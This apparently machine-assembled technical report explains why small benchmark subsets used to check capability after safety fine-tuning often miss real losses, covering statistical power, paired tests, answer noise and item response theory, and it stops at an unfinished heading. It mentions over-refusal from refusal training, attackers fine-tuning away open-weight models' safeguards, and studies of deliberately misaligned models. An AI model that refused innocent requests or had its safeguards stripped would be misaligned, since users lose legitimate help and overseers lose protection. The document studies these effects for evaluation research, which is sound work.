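# How small capability checks can hide degradation after safety-relevant fine-tuning

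## Why capability is checked after safety-relevant fine-tuning

A capability check tests whether further training has changed what a language model can do. Papers that propose ways to make models safer often report one, as do papers that show how to remove a model's safeguards. The check is usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method, and often researchers use only part of one. The usefulness of the result depends on how many questions they asked, which ones they picked, and how large a loss would matter to the people who rely on the model.

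### Fine-tuning and its safety-relevant kinds

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews evidence that the model gains most of its core knowledge at this stage. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as helpful replies to customers or worked mathematics problems. Each example changes the weights slightly, making the model more likely to produce similar text.

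In this report, the base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study, and the fine-tuned model is the same model afterwards. Many papers reserve "base model" for a model that has only been pretrained, but here it may already be a finished chat assistant. A model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training it for one purpose can interfere with others. For example, the weights that change when a model learns to decline a request for a bomb recipe may also help produce its answers about algebra.

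Refusal training is the most familiar kind of safety-relevant fine-tuning. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. These requests also contain harmless wording, and the model can learn to refuse in response to that wording as well as to the harmful content. It then refuses innocent requests with similar wording, a side effect called over-refusal. Benchmarks ordinarily count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that declines a toxicology question loses the mark even if it could have answered correctly.

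Refusal training can also weaken reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes much of this effect to safety examples that differ from the text the model would produce by itself. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three models. It found that none made a model safer while also preserving its general capability, spreading refusal beyond a few fragile components, and leaving refusal open to correction by small edits.

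Unlearning instead aims to remove specific knowledge, abilities or behaviours that a model has already acquired. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains that unlearning methods usually combine a "forget" training objective, which reduces the unwanted behaviour, with a "retain" objective, which preserves the rest. Because the purpose is to remove some capability, the check has to establish that the loss went no further than the researchers intended. For instance, dangerous knowledge about viruses is closely related to ordinary microbiology, and a retain objective can only be relied on to preserve the kind of material its training data covers.

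Some fine-tuning is meant to protect other safety training. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it further, so researchers try to make such models resistant to tampering, for example by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during their own. Casper and colleagues report that defences that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to cause major losses of general knowledge and fluency. A model trained this way may resist misuse well but have lost so much general knowledge that it is no longer useful.

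Attackers do the opposite and train the safeguards away. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically for this, and researchers do the same to measure the risk. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well models resist such changes, counts a model as successfully tampered only if it complies with more harmful requests and also keeps most of its general capability. It includes the second condition because an extreme attack can produce a model that agrees to every request but can no longer carry out most of them. A high harmfulness score for such a model would exaggerate the danger. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards unintentionally.

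Researchers also make misaligned models on purpose, to study how bad behaviour arises. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares base and fine-tuned models on eight kinds of misbehaviour and also measures their capability. If a fine-tuned model gives false medical advice, the capability check helps show whether fine-tuning changed its disposition or only made it less competent.

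### Benchmarks, items and the table of answers

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, adopts a definition of a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent an ability. In one of its examples, GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's final answer exactly matches the correct one.

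Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. Most benchmarks that matter for capability checks score each item as right or wrong, and accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. A model that answers 350 of 500 items correctly has an accuracy of 70%.

Every accuracy score is calculated from a table that *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), calls the response matrix. Each row is a model, each column is an item, and each cell records how that model did on that item. The tables vary widely in shape. The book's example for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam-style questions in 14 subject areas, has 48 models and 12,257 items, while its example for SWE-bench, which tests software repair, has 134 systems and 500 items.

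A capability check needs only two rows, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model. Provided both models answer the same items, every item falls into one of four cells. An invented example with 500 items might look like this:

| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 305 | 45 |
| Base model wrong | 40 | 110 |

The base model gets 350 of 500 items right and the fine-tuned model 345, so accuracy falls from 70% to 69%. Fine-tuning changed the outcome on 85 items, or 17%: 45 went from right to wrong (lost items) and 40 from wrong to right (gained items). Accuracy would also fall by one point if the model had barely changed, with five lost items and no gained ones. Anyone who sees only the two percentages cannot tell these cases apart. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, liken the usual practice of reporting only a benchmark's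 overall score to publishing an exam average without the evidence needed to judge how the questions worked.

### Why the check is often small

Researchers often run only a subset of a benchmark's items to save compute, most of which goes to repeated runs. Testing one model on one benchmark may take little compute, but a fine-tuning study usually compares several methods on several starting models, and each method has settings to vary, including the learning rate, the number of training steps and the choice of data. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing of tampering attacks computationally prohibitive for this reason.

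*TamperBench*'s main experiments cover 21 models and nine attacks, with a search over 40 trial settings for each pairing, or 7,560 tampering runs in all. Hossain and colleagues measure capability on 560 MMLU-Pro items, citing computational efficiency. At that size, the search requires about 4.2 million benchmark answers. The full set of 12,257 items would require about 93 million, not counting the harmfulness measurements. Domingues and colleagues face the same pressure to limit computation with 104 fine-tuned models, and they check capability on subsamples of three benchmarks, covering science questions, arithmetic word problems and instruction following.

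A small capability check can be sensible during development. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, describes subsets as useful while developers are revising a model, screening candidates or repeating a validation. It adds that researchers often still need the complete benchmark for formal reporting. A developer who uses 200 items to discard the worst of 40 training runs can tolerate some mistakes, because later tests will catch many of them. When a paper uses the same 200 items to claim that its method leaves capability intact, there is no later test to catch a mistake.

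### The usual claim and the two ways it can go wrong

Studies of safety-relevant fine-tuning claim that the intervention changed the model's safety and left its capability alone. For a defence, this means that refusals went up, and for an attack, that they went down, while accuracy held in both cases. Papers express the claim about capability in phrases such as "preserves utility" or "minimal capability loss".

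Even a small test can show that fine-tuning changed a model's safety if the change is large. Showing that capability didn't change in any important way requires stronger evidence, because a small test will often show no clear change whether or not there was one.

A check can raise a false alarm, reporting a loss when the fine-tuning caused none. This can happen because the subset contains unusually many items that the model newly gets wrong, or because the model's answers vary from one run to the next. A false alarm can lead developers to abandon a good safety method, or analysts to dismiss a dangerous attack because they think it ruins the model.

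The other error is missing a real loss of capability. Developers may then release a model that is worse than they believe, and researchers may conclude that an attack produced a capable unsafe model when it produced a damaged one. Suppose that, after fine-tuning, a model fails 200 items it used to answer correctly on a benchmark of 10,000 and gains none, a true drop of two percentage points. A random subset of 100 items would contain two of the lost items on average, and about 13% of such subsets would contain none. Even one or two lost items in the subset would give little reason to suspect a real decline.

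Conventional significance tests limit how often false alarms occur, but not how often real losses are missed. That depends on the test's power, the probability that it reports a drop of a given size when that drop exists. Many comparisons include no statistical test. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Researchers who hope to show that their method doesn't harm capability also have an incentive to use a small check, because it produces that result more easily than a large one, even if they don't intend to mislead.

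### What a claim of retention is about

"Capability was preserved" can refer to three different things, and evidence for one of them may be weak evidence for another.

The narrowest thing a capability check can measure is the score on a particular benchmark. If researchers run every item on the model before and after fine-tuning, they know the change in score, apart from variation between runs. If they run a subset, they can only estimate the change. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formally distinguished benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *New Report*, its announcement of a publication on the statistics of AI evaluation. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions from which the set might have come. Generalized accuracy is more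 uncertain because it also depends on which questions were chosen. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark when it is still uncertain whether they differ on similar questions in general.

Most readers care less about a benchmark score than about the ability the benchmark samples, such as reasoning or knowledge of biology. A score can fall for reasons largely unrelated to that ability. Hossain and colleagues found that a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that its developers had hardened against tampering scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the unhardened model. Eight points of that gap came from answers that did not follow the requested format. The rest came from wrong answers, so the loss of ability was real but smaller than the raw scores suggest. A score can also stay the same when an ability declines. Bean and colleagues point out that an exam written for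 students without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on it does not predict performance with larger numbers. Fine-tuning could damage a model's arithmetic on large numbers without changing its score on such an exam.

Usefulness in practice covers more than most benchmarks test. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Users bring a model vague requests, long documents and jobs with many steps, and they notice faults that exam questions do not measure. One such fault is over-refusal. A model may answer every chemistry item on a benchmark as well as before and still refuse a pharmacist's routine question about doses. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, NIST says that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations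 short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. To learn whether its safety-trained model still helps pharmacists, a team will have to test it on the work that pharmacists bring to it.

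## What a finding of no significant drop means

A small check often shows no significant drop whether or not fine-tuning lowered accuracy. Researchers can work out beforehand how likely a check is to miss a real drop. They need to know how many items they will run, roughly how many answers will switch from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and how large a drop they want to detect.

### Standard error, significance and power

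A model that can answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind might score 66% on one random sample of 100 and 73% on another. The standard error is the standard deviation of these scores over repeated samples, so it measures how far a single score typically lies from the true value. For questions scored right or wrong, it equals the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. For this model, it is 4.6 percentage points with 100 questions. Halving it to 2.3 points takes four times as many questions, or 400.

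Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error then describes uncertainty about the underlying skill, which is close to what NIST calls generalized accuracy. In large samples, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score and contains the true value about 95% of the time.

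A significance test assumes that there is no true difference. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would then produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%, which in a large sample means the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. "No significant drop" therefore means that the observed drop was smaller than 1.96 standard errors, which can be many points in a small check.

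By convention, an experiment should have at least 80% power to detect the difference being tested. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that experiments in language research commonly fall short of this. For MRPC, a benchmark of 1,725 sentence pairs, it estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 points for a test to have 80% power. Papers that claimed progress on MRPC reported an average gain of 0.6 points.

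### Comparing the same items before and after

Most capability checks give the base and fine-tuned models the same items. An item that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so an unlucky choice of items lowers both scores but has little effect on the difference between them. This makes a drop easier to measure than if each model were tested on different items.

To see how much easier, let l be the probability that a randomly chosen item is a lost item, and g the probability that it is a gained item. Give each lost item the value 1, each gained item the value −1 and every other item 0. The average of these values is the drop:

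drop = l − g

The square of the value is 1 for every changed item and 0 for the rest, so the average square is l + g, the changed-item rate. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

variance per item = l + g − (l − g)²

The standard error of the drop is the square root of this variance divided by the square root of n. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to test whether compressing a model has damaged it. Besides n, the formula depends on how many items changed and how unevenly they split between losses and gains. It does not include the base model's accuracy.

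The smallest detectable drop follows from the standard error. To be significant, the estimated drop has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. Estimates scatter around the true drop, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true drop must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

smallest detectable drop ≈ 2.80 × √(variance per item) / √n

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) checked the equivalent sample-size formula on real answers. For each of three pairs of models, Kotawala calculated how many items would give 80% power, then drew 1,000 random samples of that size. Between 80% and 83% of the samples gave a significant result.

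Someone who has only the two accuracy figures cannot use the paired formula and has to add the two models' separate variances. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large when accuracies are near 50% and the changed-item rate is 10%. Across 40 comparisons between models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. Kotawala credits the unpaired formula to Miller, although Miller's formula for planning sample sizes is paired.

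Standard calculators can easily lead a team to test too few items. Some return the number of items for two independent groups, and a user may then multiply it by one minus the correlation between the models' answers to allow for pairing. In Kotawala's example, three of five formulas and tools gave 515 items after this adjustment, about half the 1,028 needed.

### A three-point loss at different sample sizes

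Suppose a hypothetical model's accuracy falls from 70% to 67% after safety fine-tuning. It now fails 6.5% of items that it used to answer correctly and correctly answers 3.5% that it used to fail. The result therefore changes on 10% of items, which is about the rate that Kübler and colleagues describe as usual for compressed models. The variance of the change in score per item is 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.0991, and the standard deviation is 0.315. The table gives approximate results from applying the formulas above to random subsets of different sizes.

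| Items run | Standard error of the drop | Power to report the 3-point drop | Smallest detectable drop | Chance of seeing no drop or a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 points | 16% | 8.8 points | 21% |
| 250 | 2.0 points | 33% | 5.6 points | 8% |
| 500 | 1.4 points | 57% | 3.9 points | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point | 85% | 2.8 points | under 1% |

With 100 items, the test misses the loss about five times in six. About one check in five would show unchanged or higher accuracy, so researchers could truthfully report that their method had not reduced the score. They would need about 865 items to detect this loss with 80% power, or about 3,760 if they compared the two percentages without pairing the results by item.

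These figures also show that a non-significant result from a small check is weak evidence against a loss. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the fine-tuning had no effect and that it caused a three-point loss. A 100-item check gives a non-significant result 95% of the time in the first case and 84% of the time in the second, so such a result lowers the probability of a three-point loss only from 50% to about 47%. A non-significant result from 1,000 items lowers it to about 13%.

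Researchers who care only about drops in capability can use a one-sided test, as Kübler and colleagues do. It applies the full 5% false-alarm rate to drops, so a smaller drop counts as significant. In the example, power rises to about 24% with 100 items and 91% with 1,000, so the smaller check would still miss the drop about three times in four.

A power calculation has to use a drop chosen in advance, such as the retention margin. Card and colleagues advise against using the observed drop because the result only restates the p-value. If the observed drop is close to zero, the calculation will give low power whether the check had 100 items or 10,000.

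### McNemar's test and the number of changed items

The standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, published in 1947. It uses only the items that changed from right to wrong (losses) or from wrong to right (gains). If fine-tuning had no overall effect on accuracy, each changed item would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The large-sample version squares the difference between the numbers of losses and gains, divides by their total, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. The exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly.

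In the hypothetical example, a 100-item check contains ten changed items on average. With exactly ten, the exact test gives a significant result only if at least nine changed in the same direction. The p-value is 2.1% for a split of nine to one and 10.9% for eight to two. Since 65% of the changed items in the example are losses, the chance of getting nine or ten losses out of ten is about 9%. The table's 16% is higher because it comes from the large-sample approximation, which treats the number of items as continuous.

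The exact test also limits what a small check can detect. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of reliability in AI agents, notes that the test cannot reach significance with fewer than six changed items, even if they all change in the same direction. In a 60-task comparison, six tasks are ten percentage points. A change that improved 5% of the tasks would have been significant only about 7.9% of the time, and detecting it reliably would have taken 157 tasks. The same arithmetic applies to losses, so a 60-item check would nearly always miss the damage if fine-tuning broke one item in twenty and repaired none.

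A given drop is harder to detect when more items change result, because gains and losses that cancel out still add noise. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents respect the limits of their authorization, compares systems on 45 paired scenarios. Its smallest detectable effect is about 18.5 points if ten scenarios change result and 42.4 points if all 45 do. Readers therefore can't judge how sensitive a check was from the number of items alone.

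The choice of which version of McNemar's test to use matters in small checks. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs. The exact test was much stricter than its 5% limit requires, which reduced its power. Its false-alarm rates were barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed result from each one-sided p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it was almost as powerful as the large-sample test.

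Both kinds of calculation help with the two cases from the previous section, in which accuracy fell by one point on 500 items. With 45 items lost and 40 gained, the drop is far from significant under any version of the test. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 4.6, so the true loss could be large enough for many users to notice. With five items lost and none gained, the exact test gives a p-value of 6.25% and the mid-p test gives 3.1%, so whether the drop is significant at the 5% level depends on the test used. Yet this second result is much better news about capability, because it makes a loss of much more than two points unlikely.

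### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

The calculations so far have treated each answer as fixed. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. Even two runs of an unchanged base model will produce lost and gained items.

Miller separates the two sources of variation. Each item has an average score for each model, the score it would get over many repeated answers, and the actual answers vary around that average. For a comparison between models A and B, the number of items needed to detect a difference δ with 80% power at the 5% level is:

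n = 2.80² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' average scores on each item. Each σ² is the variance of one model's scores across repeated answers to the same item, averaged over items. K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers that each model gives per item. With one answer per item, the quantity in brackets equals the earlier variance per item, l + g − (l − g)². More answers per item reduce the contribution of the σ² terms but do not change ω².

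Miller's first example has no answer noise and an ω² of 1/9, so detecting a three-point difference takes 969 items. This is close to the 865 in the 70-to-67 example because the two variances are similar. The second example has 198 items and substantial answer noise. The smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per item and 7.5 with ten. The formula implies that even unlimited repetition would reduce it only to about 6.6 points, because all the remaining noise would come from the choice of questions. Miller says that these values are assumed rather than measured.

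*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the two kinds of noise across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. When models answered the same questions, answer noise was usually larger than question noise, so averaging over repeated answers helped a good deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. To be detected with 80% power, a true difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large as these thresholds.

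Wang's results bear closely on fine-tuning because they include two training runs that started from the same model. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the question noise was only about a sixth of the answer noise. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of the models raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. A base model and its fine-tuned version are also closely related, so a team with few items may gain a lot by collecting several answers to each one. However, this evidence comes from one pair of runs, and fine-tuning that changes how a model responds to whole classes of question could produce more question noise.

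Wang also gives a rule of thumb for comparisons with one answer per item, which is that the variance of the difference is about p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. At 70% accuracy this is 0.21, twice the figure in the 70-to-67 example, so detecting a three-point drop would take about 1,830 items. A team planning a check cannot know its changed-item rate exactly. Because the two variance figures differ so much, it is useful to estimate the rate from a small pilot run or from answers from an earlier fine-tuning of the same model.

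Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, is a less reliable remedy. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because a model that gets an item right 60% of the time may then get it right every time, which replaces variation between answers to the same question with variation between questions. On a coding benchmark, Wang found that most of the noise came from variation between answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from variation between questions at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

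Setting the temperature to zero does not remove answer noise completely. Kübler and colleagues explain that rounding errors can make the same model give different answers on different hardware, or when it processes a request alongside a different set of other requests. They cite work that found such causes changed reasoning models' accuracy by up to 9%. Some of the changed answers in any capability check may therefore be unrelated to the fine-tuning. Running the base model twice would show how many answers change without it.

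### Leaderboard gaps and items that come in groups

Public leaderboards give some idea of how often ordinary comparisons are too small to detect a difference between models. Kotawala calls a gap between two models unresolved when it is smaller than the smallest detectable difference for that benchmark and pair. On four tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 gaps were unresolved. All gaps of two points or less were unresolved, as were four of the ten gaps between two and five points. All larger gaps were resolved. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 items, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were unresolved.

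An unresolved gap may still be real, or even significant. Most of the leaderboard comparisons also involve models from different developers, which probably disagree on more items than a model and its fine-tuned version do. But the benchmarks had far more items than many capability checks do, and papers often describe gaps of one or two points as minimal loss.

All these calculations assume that items are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for shared passages roughly tripled the standard error of a single model's score on the reading benchmark DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, it changed the standard error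 by only 10%.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested small subsets of GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of a school mathematics problem from one template by changing details such as names and numbers. The standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten versions each of ten templates. With only ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals were about as wide as with 100, but they contained the true score only about half the time.

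Qiu found that software tasks from the same code repository resembled one another much less than the items in these groups do. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories was about as informative as drawing 26 at random from the whole benchmark. Qiu also showed that a team can estimate the effect of grouping in advance from earlier results on the same benchmark and widen its intervals accordingly. This is particularly useful for small subsets, because a check with only two or three groups provides almost no evidence about how much groups differ.

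Qiu's figures are for one model's score. When two models are compared, the difficulty they share cancels out, so clustering is a problem only if the lost and gained items themselves cluster. When Kotawala grouped MMLU-Pro's items by subject, the correlation within subjects was close to zero for most pairs of models but large for a few. The models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 items would have been enough to detect if the items were independent. Allowing for subjects raised that number to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains, because the gap came mainly from particular subjects. It also raised the number of unresolved gaps from four of nine to six of nine.

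Safety fine-tuning could easily produce the same pattern, for example if a model began refusing chemistry and biology questions but answered everything else as before. The adjustment matters most when a claim extends to subjects the benchmark does not cover. It matters much less when the claim is only about these 14 subjects and the subset is drawn at random from all of them. Kotawala presents the result as a sensitivity test, and other ways of grouping the items left five to nine gaps unresolved.

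### Intervals in small samples

The rule of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. With few items, the approximation can be poor. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items with known true accuracies and counted how often different intervals contained the true value. At 100 items, the usual 95% interval for one model's accuracy contained it 92.5% of the time. That interval did worse on smaller benchmarks, and so did the popular bootstrap method, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed items.

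The standard error formula fails most clearly at the extremes. If a model gets every item right, the formula gives zero, and the confidence interval shrinks to a single point. The same thing happens in a paired check when no item's result changes. Suppose a team runs 100 items and the two models' results match on every one. The estimated drop is zero, with a standard error of zero. But if fine-tuning had broken 3% of all items in the benchmark's population, about 5% of random 100-item samples would still contain none of them, so the interval should extend to a drop of about three points.

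Bowyer and colleagues recommend estimating one model's accuracy with either the Wilson interval, a formula that stays accurate in small samples, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a range of plausible accuracies and updates it with the observed answers. They recommend the Bayesian approach for paired comparisons between two models, because with few items, the intervals from every other method they tried contained the true value much less often than stated.

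This is compatible with Fagerland and colleagues' finding that the large-sample McNemar test works well with as few as 100 pairs. They measured how often the test gave a false alarm when there was no true change, and that rate never went above 5.4%, whereas Bowyer and colleagues measured whether intervals contained the true difference across a wide range of differences. A claim that capability was preserved depends on the interval, since its upper end shows how large a loss the data still allow.

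The problem mostly goes away once a check has a few hundred items. In simulations with 500 items, Kotawala found that five versions of the paired test, including the bootstrap, had false-alarm rates within about one percentage point of 5%. For smaller evaluations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) provides software that chooses a suitable method automatically. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, and the software reports no statistics below 15. Better intervals show the uncertainty in a small check but can't reduce it. In the 70-to-67 example, a correct interval from 100 items would still be about 12 points wide.

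### Why significant losses from small checks are too large

When a small check does find a significant drop, it usually overstates the drop's size. In the 70-to-67 example, a drop on 100 items must be at least six points to be significant, because the exact test requires at least six more losses than gains. The true drop is three points, so a sample reaches significance only if chance at least doubles the loss. By the normal approximation, the significant drops average about 7.8 points, 2.6 times the true drop.

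When a test has low power, a significant result tends to exaggerate the true difference. Card and colleagues call this a Type M error, for magnitude. In their example, two models differ on 10% of items and one is truly two points better. With 500 items, power is about 25% and a significant result exaggerates the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1. A significant result can also point the wrong way, which they call a Type S error, for sign. This is rare in the 70-to-67 example, at about 1% of significant results even with 100 items, but it becomes more common as power falls.

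Exaggerated losses can distort the choice between safety methods. A developer who tests several kinds of refusal training on 100 items each and discards any with a significant drop may reject a method that lowers the score by three points because the test showed a drop of eight. Another method with the same true drop may pass because its sample happened to contain fewer of the items the model no longer answers correctly. Someone who later collects the published results would find large losses for some methods and none for others, even though all of them had done about the same damage.

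## Item response theory and which questions can reveal a loss

Whether a check detects a loss depends on which questions it contains as well as how many. If most of a benchmark is easy for a model, the model can become noticeably weaker and still answer nearly all of it correctly. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, relates the chance of a right answer to the test-taker's ability and the properties of the question. Researchers can use it to predict which questions a weakened model will start to fail.

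### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Many studies of language models use the two-parameter logistic model. It gives the probability p that a language model answers an item correctly as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The language model's ability, θ, is a single number used for all items. An item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale and is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, measures how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. If discrimination is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well on the item. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers often set the average ability of the models they study to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

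Researchers estimate these numbers from the answers of source models, which are models already run on the benchmark. They can then hold the item values fixed and estimate a new model's ability from its answers to any subset of the items. Two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates, because the estimate depends on which items they got right. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), two models both score 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, but their estimated abilities are 1.2 and 0.6 because one did better on the harder items. Fine-tuning could therefore lower a model's estimated ability without lowering its accuracy.

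On a multiple-choice item with four options, a model that knows nothing about the subject will still be right about a quarter of the time. The three-parameter model allows for this with a guessing parameter, c:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Guessing flattens the curve. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) gives the slope at an item's difficulty as a(1 − c)/4, so a guessing rate c of 25% reduces the slope by a quarter. The model then loses fewer right answers for the same fall in ability.

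Some items require more than one ability. A physics problem may need both knowledge of physics and skill in algebra. The multidimensional model gives each language model several abilities and each item a separate weight for each ability. With two abilities, a(θ − b) becomes a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d, where d reflects the item's difficulty. The abilities in this formula are compensatory, which *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains as one ability making up for the lack of another. A language model whose algebra has got worse may keep its score on such problems if its physics has improved.

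### How much information an item provides

Fisher information measures how much an answer to an item narrows down a model's ability. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a²p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer. It peaks at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of answering correctly, and approaches zero when success or failure is almost certain. Information also depends on the square of discrimination, so doubling discrimination quadruples the information if p stays the same.

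Adding up the information from every item in a test gives the standard error of the ability estimate. Let u be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of θ at which the sum of a(u − p) over all items equals zero. Each term has a variance of a²p(1 − p), so the variance of the sum equals the total information. The sum also falls at a rate equal to the total information as θ rises, because the slope of p is ap(1 − p). Dividing the standard deviation of the sum by this rate gives

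standard error of ability ≈ 1 / √(total information)

Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's ability by 0.3 and every item has a discrimination of 1.5. The drop in the model's chance of answering an item correctly depends heavily on how difficult that item was for the base model.

| Item's difficulty compared with the base model's ability | Chance of success before | Chance after | Fall | Information before |
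|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (a matched item) | 50% | 39% | 11.1 points | 0.56 |
| Two units easier | 95% | 93% | 2.5 points | 0.10 |
| Two units harder, no guessing | 5% | 3% | 1.7 points | 0.10 |
| Two units harder, 25% guessing rate | 29% | 27% | 1.2 points | 0.01 |

The matched item carries about 5.5 times as much information as the item two units easier. Detecting this loss with 80% power would take about 320 matched items or about 1,430 of the easier ones.

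Both totals are probably too high for a real fine-tuned model. IRT treats each answer as an independent draw once ability is fixed, so two models of equal ability would get different results on about half of all matched items. A base model and its fine-tuned version usually differ on far fewer.

### Ceiling and floor effects

A benchmark is saturated when models get nearly everything right, and its score barely moves when ability falls. If every item's difficulty were four units below the model's ability in the example, the loss would lower accuracy by only 0.14 points. A benchmark that is far too hard would also hide the loss, because a model guessing among four answer options would score about 25% both before and after.

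Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, followed OLMo2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, through the last 30% of its pretraining. Its accuracy on 500 items from HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark it had nearly mastered, did not improve consistently, but its estimated ability kept rising when the items were chosen to match its level.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's initial weights. After training on 210 billion tokens (pieces of text), the models scored about 26% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions where guessing would score about 25%. They scored about 37% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full text instead of their letters. Because the standard, letter-based score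 was already close to guessing, fine-tuning could have removed much of what these models knew without visibly lowering it.

Many items in a benchmark may show little difference between models even when the overall score is neither very high nor very low. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, collected 20 answers per item from each of six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They found no overall rise in correctness from the weakest model to the strongest on 62% of the items in PopQA, a set of factual questions.

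### Adaptive testing

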